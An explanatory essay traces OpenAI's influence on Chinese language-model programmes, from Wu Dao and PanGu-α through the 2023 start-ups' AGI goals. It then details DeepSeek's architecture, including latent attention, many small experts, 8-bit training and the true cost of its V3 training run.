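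Chinese labs already had relevant experience when GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Members of the CPM team had worked on adding stores of facts to models like BERT, including one they also called ERNIE. Jie Tang, the Tsinghua professor who led Wu Dao, had launched AMiner, a database of academic researchers, in 2006 and a Chinese-English knowledge base called XLORE in 2013. In May 2020, the three state-backed labs were between one and three years old.

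Some of the hardware was probably already being developed when GPT-3 appeared. According to PCNL's project page, *PanGu-α Introduction*, Peng Cheng Lab led the joint team and ran the training on its Cloud Brain II system. A lab is unlikely to have planned, funded and built a machine of that size in the months after reading the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 more plausibly changed what the lab used the machine for. Private money also went into hardware after GPT-3, including chips bought by High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek.

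GPT-3 had an effect that T5 had not, although both showed that larger models do better. T5's users still had to fine-tune it for each task, so a larger version looked like a more expensive way to gain a few points on a benchmark. GPT-3 showed that one model could do many tasks from instructions and examples in the prompt. That gave developers a reason to pay for larger models, and to choose a plain next-word predictor over the designs that did best after fine-tuning.

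In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, the better design depended on whether the model was fine-tuned. They trained two models of 13 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. One used only the preceding words, like GPT-3, while the other used the whole prompt in both directions. After fine-tuning, the two-sided model scored higher on a set of Chinese tests, 72.7 to 69.1. Without fine-tuning, the GPT-style model scored slightly higher on a related set, 56.9 to 55.8. The team chose the GPT style for Yuan 1.0 because fine-tuning a model with 245 billion parameters would have cost too much.

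GPT-3's design and training methods also helped, though more of this information was available elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues followed OpenAI's published method for filtering out low-quality web pages. Inspur's settings were close to those of Brown and colleagues, and its 13-billion-parameter models had the same learning rate and the same number of layers and training tokens as GPT-3's version of that size. Copying these choices saved some expensive trial and error.

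But the transformer and the recent work on very large mixtures of experts had both come from Google. Wu and colleagues drew on Nvidia's Megatron-LM for ways to divide a model among chips. *CPM-2* (2021) cites both Megatron-LM and mT5, Google's multilingual version of T5 and the main model that CPM-2 was meant to outperform.

The Chinese programmes therefore depended on OpenAI to different degrees. Even without GPT-3, BAAI and Alibaba could have built their giant mixture-of-experts models on roughly the same schedule after seeing the Switch Transformer. PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 are harder to explain without GPT-3, because their developers spent heavily on a design whose main advantage OpenAI had only just demonstrated. Rethink Priorities guessed that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months. The effect on Chinese labs could well have been larger, because they had been building much smaller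 models.

### The fear of being shut out

OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, which let outside software send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers, and it did not offer the API in China. In a 2021 BAAI video, one of the institute's experts warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models became an important strategic resource. He compared developing large models to an arms race and said that BAAI had a duty to release its own.

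OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 behind an API gave Chinese institutions a motive that had little to do with the model's technical merits. If a foreign company could withhold the best model, China needed one of its own, even if it was somewhat worse. OpenAI had cited the risk of misuse as a reason for restricting access, so a measure meant partly to improve safety may have encouraged others to compete. Google's T5 and mT5, whose weights anyone could download, would have given BAAI much less reason to fear exclusion.

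It is hard to say how much this fear mattered. Officials and researchers who want funding have a reason to talk about blockades, and Chinese companies also used national pride to advertise their models. But the complaint that GPT-3 was closed also appears in the technical papers, from CPM onwards.

### Why none of these programmes produced ChatGPT

By the summer of 2022, Chinese developers had at least one model that was roughly as good as the original GPT-3. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a model of this kind further, first on answers that people had written and then on people's rankings of the model's answers. This taught the model to respond to a request instead of just continuing the text.

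The papers on CPM, PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 describe nothing similar, and Yuan 1.0 had the faults that this kind of training reduces. When Wu and colleagues gave it an opening about the persistence of patriarchy, it claimed that women's social status depends on their fertility, but after an optimistic opening about women in the workforce, it wrote that women were competent to do any job. It also tended to repeat itself in articles of more than 1,000 characters.

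Inspur worked around some of these problems without changing the model. On a test that asks whether a product review is positive or negative, Yuan 1.0 at first got 54.3% right, barely better than guessing. To correct for the model's general bias toward certain words, the team compared the probability it assigned to each label after the review with the probability it assigned to the same label after an empty prompt. This correction, along with adding synonyms for each label, raised the score to 86.9%. The method works well for a benchmark with fixed answers, but it does not help someone who types in an ordinary question.

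The developers also aimed at a different kind of success, publicising parameter counts and leaderboard rankings. Zeng and colleagues ran few-shot tests only on the versions of PanGu-α with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, and presented the full model mainly through samples of its poems, summaries, stories and dialogue. BAAI's researchers discussed uses for Wu Dao such as captioning videos, drafting press releases and helping citizens deal with the bureaucracy.

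Few outsiders could try the models. In January 2023, Ding and Xiao found only four that were publicly accessible, and two of those required applicants to describe their background and intended use. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, and it used customers' requests to train later models to follow instructions. The Chinese labs had far fewer such requests, and fewer chances to notice what ordinary people wanted.

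BAAI's structure may also have made it harder to develop a product. Wu Dao involved more than 100 researchers from several universities and institutes, who worked on separate models with different purposes. In April 2022 BAAI admitted to plagiarism in a 200-page survey of large models with nearly 100 authors. Ding and Xiao take this as a sign that BAAI struggled to coordinate and check the work of so many people.

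This failure was not unique to China. Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021 but had not released a general chatbot to the public when ChatGPT appeared. Chinese developers were interested in conversation too. In June 2021 Tsinghua enrolled a "virtual student" named Hua Zhibing, which ran on Wu Dao. BAAI had developed it with the chatbot company Xiaoice and with Zhipu, a start-up that Tang's team had founded.

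Wu Dao's people and methods outlasted its giant model. Zhipu helped develop GLM-130B, so it already had a large pretrained model when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Zhilin Yang, who founded the start-up Moonshot AI in 2023, co-wrote the paper on Wu Dao's training text that *GLM-130B* (2022) cites.

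## ChatGPT, the 2023 start-ups and their goal of AGI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next year, Chinese founders set up five of the seven start-ups that later led the country's work on language models outside the big technology companies. The other two, Zhipu and MiniMax, already existed.

### The seven start-ups

The table quotes a company's aim only where a filing, a mission statement or a founder's remark gives the wording. Zhipu's aim comes from a 2026 statement under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas, and MiniMax's comes from its listing document. Moonshot's comes from its chief executive, quoted in *An anon asks the question*, an early-2025 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. DeepSeek's comes from its mission statement, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

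| Company | Founded | Before ChatGPT? | Founders' background | Aim in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | Yes | Tsinghua researchers, including Jie Tang, who led Wu Dao | "enabling machines to think like humans" |
| MiniMax | Early 2022 | Yes | Yan Junjie, a former executive at the computer-vision company SenseTime | AI for "the full range of human intellectual tasks" |
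| Moonshot AI | 2023 | No | Zhilin Yang, a former researcher at Google Brain and Meta AI, with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin | AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" |
| Baichuan | 2023 | No | Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou | – |
| 01.AI | 2023 | No | Kai-Fu Lee, who had worked at Apple and Google | – |
| StepFun | 2023 | No | Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive | – |
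| DeepSeek | May 2023 | No | Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity" |

MiniMax is good evidence that some Chinese founders didn't need ChatGPT to get started. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026), an account of a Linux Foundation executive's visits to Chinese labs, dates the company to 2021, while DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm MiniMax targets up to $539m in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives early 2022, both before ChatGPT's release. MiniMax had already trained text models, and its first product had about 100,000 users by the end of 2022.

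Zhipu's case is less clear. Its company profile in Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) mentions knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the links between them) alongside language models. Tang's team had been building such databases for years, so language models may not have been central to the company in 2019.

### What ChatGPT changed

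*China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by the German think tank MERICS, says that universities and private companies entered the field en masse after ChatGPT. OpenAI had shown that people wanted a chatbot, and the newcomers could start quickly because much of the method for building one was public. Baichuan and 01.AI, for example, both used the architecture of Meta's Llama.

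The newcomers also had a protected home market. MERICS notes that China quickly banned the leading Western models, so a Chinese chatbot did not have to be as good as ChatGPT to find users. Some local governments gave start-ups vouchers that typically covered 20% to 50% of their computing costs. Shenzhen was the most generous, offering up to 500 million yuan a year in total.

ChatGPT had a weaker effect on investment. MERICS describes private funding as ample, but it was small by American standards. As of early 2025, ChinaTalk put Alibaba's and Tencent's investment in Zhipu at $341 million and Alibaba's investment in Moonshot at $1 billion, while Microsoft had invested $14 billion in OpenAI.

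In a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said that ChatGPT had discouraged frontier research in China because investors and large technology companies concluded that the gap was too big and chose to build applications instead. Liang was contrasting DeepSeek with its competitors, so he had a reason to exaggerate their timidity. But ChatGPT could plausibly have both encouraged Chinese firms, by showing that such a model was possible, and discouraged them, by showing how far ahead OpenAI was.

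Investors put in much larger sums after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, which DealStreetAsia credits with boosting their interest in Chinese AI. White reports that Moonshot's valuation rose from $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $20 billion in spring 2026, and that the company raised $3.9 billion in six months. ChatGPT therefore explains the founding of many of these companies better than the later funding that let them compete.

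### DeepSeek began with a hedge fund's chips

In May 2023, before DeepSeek had released a model, Liang told the Chinese business outlet Waves why he had founded it (Yu, 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*). He had studied AI at Zhejiang University and was convinced by 2008 that it would change the world. In 2015 he founded High-Flyer, a fund that trades using computer models, and many of its original staff had worked on AI.

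He named AlexNet as the first shock. This image-recognition network from the University of Toronto made far fewer errors than its rivals in 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded. He said GPT-3 then made it clear that progress would take a great deal of computing power. He thought ChatGPT had made its biggest impression on outsiders.

High-Flyer's chip purchases fit this account, though they don't prove it. The fund had about 100 GPUs in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019. Its first large cluster, Firefly I, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. In 2021 the fund began investing in Firefly II, which cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Even in 2023, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, by one Chinese magazine's count.

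High-Flyer's number of GPUs had already grown tenfold in the four years before GPT-3. At that rate it would have reached 10,000 in about 2023, so GPT-3 may have brought the larger cluster forward by only a year or two. That would still have mattered a lot, because High-Flyer could not have bought the same chips freely if it had waited for ChatGPT. América TeVé's *El creador de DeepSeek inició como emprendedor de fondos de cobertura*, an Associated Press story, reports that High-Flyer described its cluster in a social-media post in the summer of 2022. The United States restricted sales of the A100 to China shortly afterwards.

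The post confirms that High-Flyer had the chips before ChatGPT, but doesn't explain why it bought them. A fund that had managed more than 100 billion yuan might have wanted them for trading. Liang told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few cards and that he was mainly curious about what AI could do. But by then he was recruiting researchers for a new AI company and had reason to present the purchase as foresight.

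Ten thousand A100s running at 40% of their theoretical top speed could do all the computation in GPT-3's training in about three days. But High-Flyer only started hiring for DeepSeek at the end of 2022, as ChatGPT became popular. It announced its move into large models in April 2023 and named the company in May. A long-standing employee told White that DeepSeek began when ChatGPT made the case for language models undeniable. This gives ChatGPT a larger role than Liang did, but the two accounts are compatible. GPT-3 probably influenced the decision to buy the chips, and ChatGPT probably influenced the later decision to build a company around them.

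DeepSeek also meant to follow OpenAI technically, at least at first. Liang said it would replicate GPT-4 while researching what was still unexplained about it. He expected replication to be cheap because developers could work from public papers and code. He thought research would cost much more because it would take many experiments. He predicted that, with OpenAI leading the way, both large companies and start-ups would have their own language models by 2024.

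In the 2024 interview, Liang said that OpenAI's success was partly due to historical coincidence and that Google's lab was also immensely valuable. His comments support the view that another company would eventually have done something similar, though he did not estimate how much later.

### Where the goal of AGI came from

The companies want to build machines as capable as people, and they believe large language models are the way to do it. The ambition has many sources. Liang's interest in AI goes back to his student years. BAAI was publicly aiming for "universal intelligence" by early 2021, and two of the start-ups, Zhipu and Moonshot, have founders who worked on Wu Dao. Knowledge Atlas says that human-like thinking has been Zhipu's sole objective since 2019, but it made this claim to investors in 2026.

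The Chinese government has also backed approaches to general AI that draw little on OpenAI's work. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes general AI as a state-sponsored goal with a deliberately varied research programme. The programme includes language models, brain-inspired AI and "embodied" AI, which learns by interacting with the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider the embodied approach the most likely to produce an early form of AGI.

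But none of this shows that the Chinese companies adopted the goal independently. DeepMind had pursued AGI since 2010 and OpenAI since 2015, so both had made the idea respectable before Tsinghua researchers founded Zhipu.

The belief in language models seems much more likely to have been borrowed from OpenAI. Liang told Yu that language models were probably a necessary step towards AGI and already showed early signs of it. OpenAI's GPT models were the main evidence for that view in 2023.

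Chinese AI circles also follow American ones closely. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* found that a large online community of Chinese AGI enthusiasts relied overwhelmingly on Western sources, especially from Silicon Valley. These enthusiasts were not lab founders, but every researcher White spoke to read X (formerly Twitter) daily, even though China blocks it. *Topology of "China AI"*, by afraw, profiles an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies who also debates on LessWrong, a forum known for discussing the dangers of advanced AI.

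Fundraising is only a limited explanation for the start-ups' goal of AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2023 that many venture capitalists had concerns about funding research because they wanted products and a quick way to sell their stakes. Around early 2024, the prominent investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu dismissed AGI advocates as "delusional", according to ChinaTalk. Talk of AGI could put Chinese investors off, and DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026.

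The explanation is more convincing for companies preparing to sell shares. Knowledge Atlas tells investors that the commercial value of AGI equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens customers use. This formula is a slogan about revenue, since neither term has a defined unit with which to calculate the result.

AGI would still have been a goal without OpenAI, because DeepMind had held that goal for longer and had Google's money. But the belief that language models were the way to reach it would probably have taken hold later, since DeepMind was best known for programs that learned to play games.

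### What the Chinese missions left out

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to making AGI benefit all of humanity and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Anthropic describes its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

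Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese labs define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", which is close to OpenAI's definition. Some also share the ideal of wide access. Caproasia gives MiniMax's mission as "Intelligence with Everyone", and Liang told Yu that he wanted people to use large models cheaply and did not want the technology left to a few companies.

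Most of these start-ups left out the idea that AGI could be dangerous. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions neither safety nor the stakes for humanity. The dangers of AGI also never came up when Liang spoke with investors for four hours in May 2026, according to *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's analysis of leaked minutes.

Tang is a partial exception, because he adopted some of OpenAI's safety vocabulary along with its goal. He has described Zhipu's research as concerned with superintelligence and "superalignment", the name OpenAI gave in 2023 to its work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

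A company's mission statement is poor evidence of what it does. White found safety researchers doing real work at most major Chinese labs, but they concentrated on content moderation, regulatory compliance and misuse. He heard little of the concern about existential risk that he associates with Anthropic and OpenAI. The ambition of the safety-motivated labs has spread to China much more than their caution has.

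### Who still pursued AGI in 2026

Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the food-delivery company Meituan, came out of retirement after ChatGPT's release to found one of the early start-ups, Light Years Beyond, with $50 million. He soon withdrew and handed the company to Meituan, before the start-up could test its ambitions.

Of the seven companies in the table, 01.AI had by early 2025 backed away from building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Baichuan turned to medical AI. StepFun was still developing models for text, images and sound, and was preparing to list in Hong Kong, when White visited China in April 2026.

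Zhipu and MiniMax kept the goal of AGI and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI seeks up to 640 million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that about 70% of the money Zhipu raised was for research on general-purpose models. Zhipu lost $329 million in the first half of 2025, 12 times its revenue. In June 2026, China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reported that both companies were also seeking mainland listings to help pay for computing power, training and expansion abroad.

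Even the companies that kept AGI as their goal face commercial pressure. A participant in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) said that many Chinese teams look for customers abroad because American businesses are more willing to pay for AI products. MiniMax has invested heavily in video generation, and Moonshot in AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. Developing these products need not mean giving up on AGI, since OpenAI sells similar ones.

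DeepSeek has the strongest claim to putting research first. In The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an unconfirmed, partial transcript of the May 2026 meeting, Liang said that each model should first help DeepSeek build the next one. He considered this the fastest route to AGI. He saw the main obstacle as continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, which no lab had yet made to work.

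Other reports make the transcript more credible. The state-owned outlet Yicai also covered the meeting, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after Liang's reported comments spread online.

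The terms of DeepSeek's first outside investment are better evidence that Liang was serious about AGI than anything he said. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), the company raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang himself. Most outside investors got no voting rights and could not sell for five years. If Liang had mainly wanted to profit from enthusiasm about AGI, he would have had little reason to offer investors such unattractive terms or to put in so much of his own money.

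Only China's state-backed AI fund kept its votes. DeepSeek has since raised about 100 billion yuan more and is preparing for a possible stock-market listing in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Liang still owns 67.4% of the company, so he can set its direction unless the government intervenes.

Among the large technology companies, Alibaba has been the plainest about pursuing AGI, which its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called the company's "ultimate goal". ChinaTalk quotes his reasoning that AGI could perform more than 80% of human capabilities and that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so achieving AGI would create the world's largest industry. Baidu's Robin Li was more doubtful, saying that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it.

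### Do Chinese companies pursue AGI in earnest?

ChinaTalk staged this dispute as a debate and judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about government policy. China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, first endorsed developing 通用人工智能 in spring 2023. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and a later article in the party newspaper took it to mean systems that can do several tasks. One ministry's funding programme for "AGI" planned data centres with 1,024 GPUs, a tenth of what High-Flyer already had.

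The sceptic also argued that companies lacked conviction. China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had spread them over many smaller sites. Alibaba planned to spend $52.4 billion on cloud and AI hardware over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

The argument about chips is weaker than it looks. MERICS reports that in 2024 Nvidia sold China more than a million H20s, chips it had weakened to comply with US export rules. A million H20s could do less than a million of the chips American companies were buying. According to The Standard, Liang told investors in 2026 that computing power was DeepSeek's biggest constraint.

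Some of the financial evidence is also out of date. In early 2025, ChinaTalk valued OpenAI at $300 billion and none of the major Chinese start-ups, apart from DeepSeek, at more than $3.3 billion. In 2026 Zhipu's stock-market value reached $119 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic were each approaching $1 trillion. The ratio of the top American valuation to the top Chinese one, excluding DeepSeek, had fallen from about 90 to 1 to less than 10 to 1. But a high share price doesn't itself give a company money to spend, and Zhipu had raised only $558 million from its Hong Kong listing.

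Analysts disagree about how to read China's AI policy documents. The newsletter High Capacity notes that China's "AI+" initiative focuses on applications and does not directly mention AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that the same initiative ties frontier models to long-term national goals. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, quotes a policy text that calls for exploring "pathways" to AGI but also encourages work on several other kinds of AI.

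Much of the dispute is about what counts as pursuing AGI. If it means concentrating a nation's chips on a system expected within a few years, China was not doing so in early 2025. Asia Society found in 2026 that Chinese labs still saw AGI as one long-term goal among several. If it means making real sacrifices to develop more general AI, DeepSeek qualifies, and Zhipu probably does too. Alibaba's spending is harder to interpret, because it would need many of the same data centres to serve its cloud customers.

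A company that mainly wants customers will follow any successful product, so a popular chatbot from Google would have drawn it in just as ChatGPT did. DeepSeek depended less on a commercial example, since Liang was buying chips before most people could see a business in language models. But by his own account he took that lesson from GPT-3, so even the most committed of the Chinese start-ups owed part of its head start to OpenAI.

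## DeepSeek's architecture and training efficiency

### A first model close to Meta's Llama

DeepSeek's first general language models contained little original design. The DeepSeek LLM paper, published in January 2024, describes two dense models, with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. Dense models use every parameter to process every token. The architecture largely followed Meta's Llama, including its activation function and its method of encoding each token's position. However, DeepSeek gave the larger model 95 layers, compared with 80 in Llama 2 70B, and measured its own scaling laws before choosing the training settings.

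In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang Wenfeng said that copying Llama made sense for anyone who wanted to launch a product quickly. But he estimated that Llama's design was two generations behind the best designs in training efficiency and running costs. DeepSeek wanted more capability from limited resources, so it began to change the design.

The table shows how its main models grew. The compute column uses the rule of 6 operations per active parameter per token.

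| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | Jan 2024 | 67 billion | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
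| V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V2 had three and a half times as many parameters as the 67-billion-parameter model but used less than a third as many for each token. DeepSeek could therefore train it on four times as much text with about 27% more compute.

### Multi-head latent attention

V2's most original feature changed how the model stores information about earlier text. A language model uses this information through many attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, each head computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. To process a new token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving the most weight to the best matches.

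The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the model writes, so the software saves them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read through it to produce the next one. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains that memory speed then limits the model more than arithmetic speed does.

V2 and V3 have 128 heads in each layer, and each head's keys and values contain 128 numbers. With ordinary attention, the cache for one token in one layer would hold:

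2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses them. The model multiplies the token's internal state by a matrix that squeezes it into 512 numbers, called the latent vector. Other matrices can expand this vector into keys and values for all 128 heads. Training adjusts the compressing and expanding matrices together, so the model learns which information to keep. The cache then holds:

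512 + 64 = 576 numbers

That is 57 times fewer. The model also doesn't have to expand the vector while generating text. An attention head's score is the product of a query and a key, each of which comes from a matrix multiplication, so the software can merge the two matrices in advance and compare the query directly with the compressed vector.

The extra 64 numbers encode a token's position. Llama and DeepSeek mark position by rotating the token's queries and keys through an angle that depends on it. A rotation between the two matrices would prevent the software from merging them, so DeepSeek put the position into a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share.

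Zhao and colleagues compare the caches of three models, with each number stored in two bytes. The first row of the table is for a hypothetical version of V3 with ordinary attention.

| Model | Numbers per layer | Layers | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 with ordinary attention | 32,768 | 61 | 4.0 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB |
| V3 with MLA | 576 | 61 | 70 KB |

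V3's cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 9 GB, which fits easily on one H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used. With ordinary attention, the cache would take about 512 GB, more than six H800s can hold.

Llama and Qwen use grouped-query attention, a method from Google that stores less than ordinary attention. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, proposed multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values. Google researchers later developed the grouped-query version, in which small groups of heads share a set. Both methods save memory by giving the heads less variety to work with. MLA instead lets each head derive its own keys and values from the shared vector, and in DeepSeek's tests it scored higher than ordinary attention.

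Zhao and colleagues credit the Google methods as inspiration. Liang said that a young researcher had the idea of designing an alternative after surveying how attention had evolved, and that a team then spent months getting it to work. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 2 had already used shared keys and values in large models, so the AI researcher quoted in the interview's introduction exaggerated in saying that hardly anyone had successfully modified attention since its invention. Still, MLA did more than adjust these earlier methods, and it is the strongest example of original design in DeepSeek's early work.

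### Many small experts

Besides attention, each transformer layer passes every token through a feed-forward network, which contains most of the model's parameters. A mixture of experts splits this network into sub-networks called experts, and a router scores how well each one suits the token. Google's GShard sent each token to two experts, and its Switch Transformer sent each token to one.

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) identified two weaknesses in these designs. With only 8 or 16 experts, each has to learn many unrelated subjects. Several experts also learn the same common material, such as basic grammar, which wastes parameters.

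To address the first weakness, DeepSeek cut each expert into smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them for each token, which leaves the amount of computation unchanged. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router picks 8 of 64 and has more than 4.4 billion. To address the second weakness, DeepSeek set aside a few shared experts that process every token, so the others don't all need to learn the same common knowledge.

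The team first tested the design on models with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Its model matched the performance of a GShard model that had 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. It also came close to a dense model with the same total number of parameters, which the team treats as the upper limit for a mixture of experts.

A 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model performed about as well as the company's 7-billion-parameter dense model while using about 40% as much computation. Both models trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the comparison is a fairly good test of the architecture. The same comparison with Llama 2 7B is a weaker test because DeepSeek's training text may account for some of the result.

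Dai and colleagues credit the idea of shared experts to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft, who developed it for engineering reasons. Mixtures of experts date from 1991. DeepSeek's contribution was to combine shared experts with much smaller specialised ones and show that this made better use of the same computation.

A mixture of experts can also go wrong when the router keeps choosing the same few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy, which Dai and colleagues used, adds a penalty to the training loss:

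penalty = α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … )

Here f is the number of tokens an expert received divided by its fair share, P is the average score the router gave it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the scores of overloaded experts. But this conflicts with the main goal of training, which is to predict text, and Dai and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty harms performance.

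V3 mostly replaced the penalty with a bias term for each expert. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it chooses where to send a token. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. Suppose expert A scores 0.40 and expert B scores 0.38, but A has been overloaded and has a bias of −0.03. A's adjusted score is 0.37, so the token goes to B. The bias affects only this choice, and the model still weights B's output by its original score.

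This change is small but elegant. DeepSeek has kept it since, along with a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The savings from V2's design let DeepSeek charge 1 yuan per million tokens in May 2024, which the interviewers put at about a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their own prices. Liang said that DeepSeek made a small profit at that price, and that the larger companies had higher costs and were subsidising their customers.

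### What V3 added

V3, released in December 2024, kept both inventions and was nearly three times as large as its predecessor. It sends each token to eight specialised experts and one shared expert. It also added two methods to speed up training and text generation.

In multi-token prediction, a small extra module learns to predict the token after next while the main model learns to predict the next one. This gives the model more to learn from each stretch of text. It can also speed up text generation, because the module predicts an extra token that the main model checks during its next step. DeepSeek reported that these predictions were right 85% to 90% of the time, making generation about 1.8 times as fast.

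The gain was useful because V3's experts sit on many different chips, and every token has to travel to the right ones and back. Zhao and colleagues calculate that on DeepSeek's network each trip through a layer takes at least 242 microseconds. With 61 layers, that adds up to at least 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens a second. The same calculation for Nvidia's faster GB200 system gives about 1,200 tokens a second. Both are theoretical limits, but they show why DeepSeek had to focus so much on moving data.

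DeepSeek's multi-token prediction method came mainly from Meta, where Gloeckle and colleagues published it in April 2024. DeepSeek cites their work as its inspiration. Meta's version predicted several future tokens independently, while DeepSeek's takes the intervening token into account when predicting a later one. Microsoft researchers had already trained a model to predict several words ahead in 2020. DeepSeek improved an existing idea and used it in a much larger model.

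V3 also did much of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take up half the memory, and Nvidia's chips can process them up to twice as fast. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. Small numbers can round down to zero and large ones can exceed the range, and these errors may build up over trillions of tokens. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, so that an unusually large number would affect only the numbers in its own block, and did the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

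Nvidia had built 8-bit arithmetic into its chips, and Microsoft researchers had already trained smaller language models with it. DeepSeek was the first to publish evidence that 8-bit training worked at V3's scale. This was valuable to other developers, who would otherwise have had to risk an expensive failed run to find out.

### What the $5.6 million covers

V3's reported training cost attracted more attention than any of these methods. The calculation is simple:

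2,788,000 H800 hours × $2 per hour = $5,576,000

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. Willison notes in *deepseek v3* that Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B on a similar amount of text.

Most of the difference comes from V3 using only a few experts at a time. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. Combined with the token counts and GPU hours, these figures imply that DeepSeek got only about 11% more computation out of each GPU hour than Meta. That is a modest gain given V3's faster 8-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek's engineers also had to work around the connections between H800s, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with US export rules.

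The $5.6 million also leaves out most of the cost of developing such a model. DeepSeek states in its paper that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and the $2 an hour used to calculate it is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek also used its R1 reasoning models to improve V3 after pretraining, so some of V3's ability came from the work on those models.

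Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* attributes the confusion more to the public reaction than to DeepSeek. It also estimates that only three to five other labs had done this kind of engineering well, so a newcomer could not have repeated it with $5.6 million alone.

The total cost is hard to estimate because nobody outside the company knows how many chips it had. ChinaTalk cites chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H800. Renting 50,000 of them for a year at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $876 million, about 157 times the price of V3's final run. Even if the guess is several times too high, the final run was a small part of the total cost.

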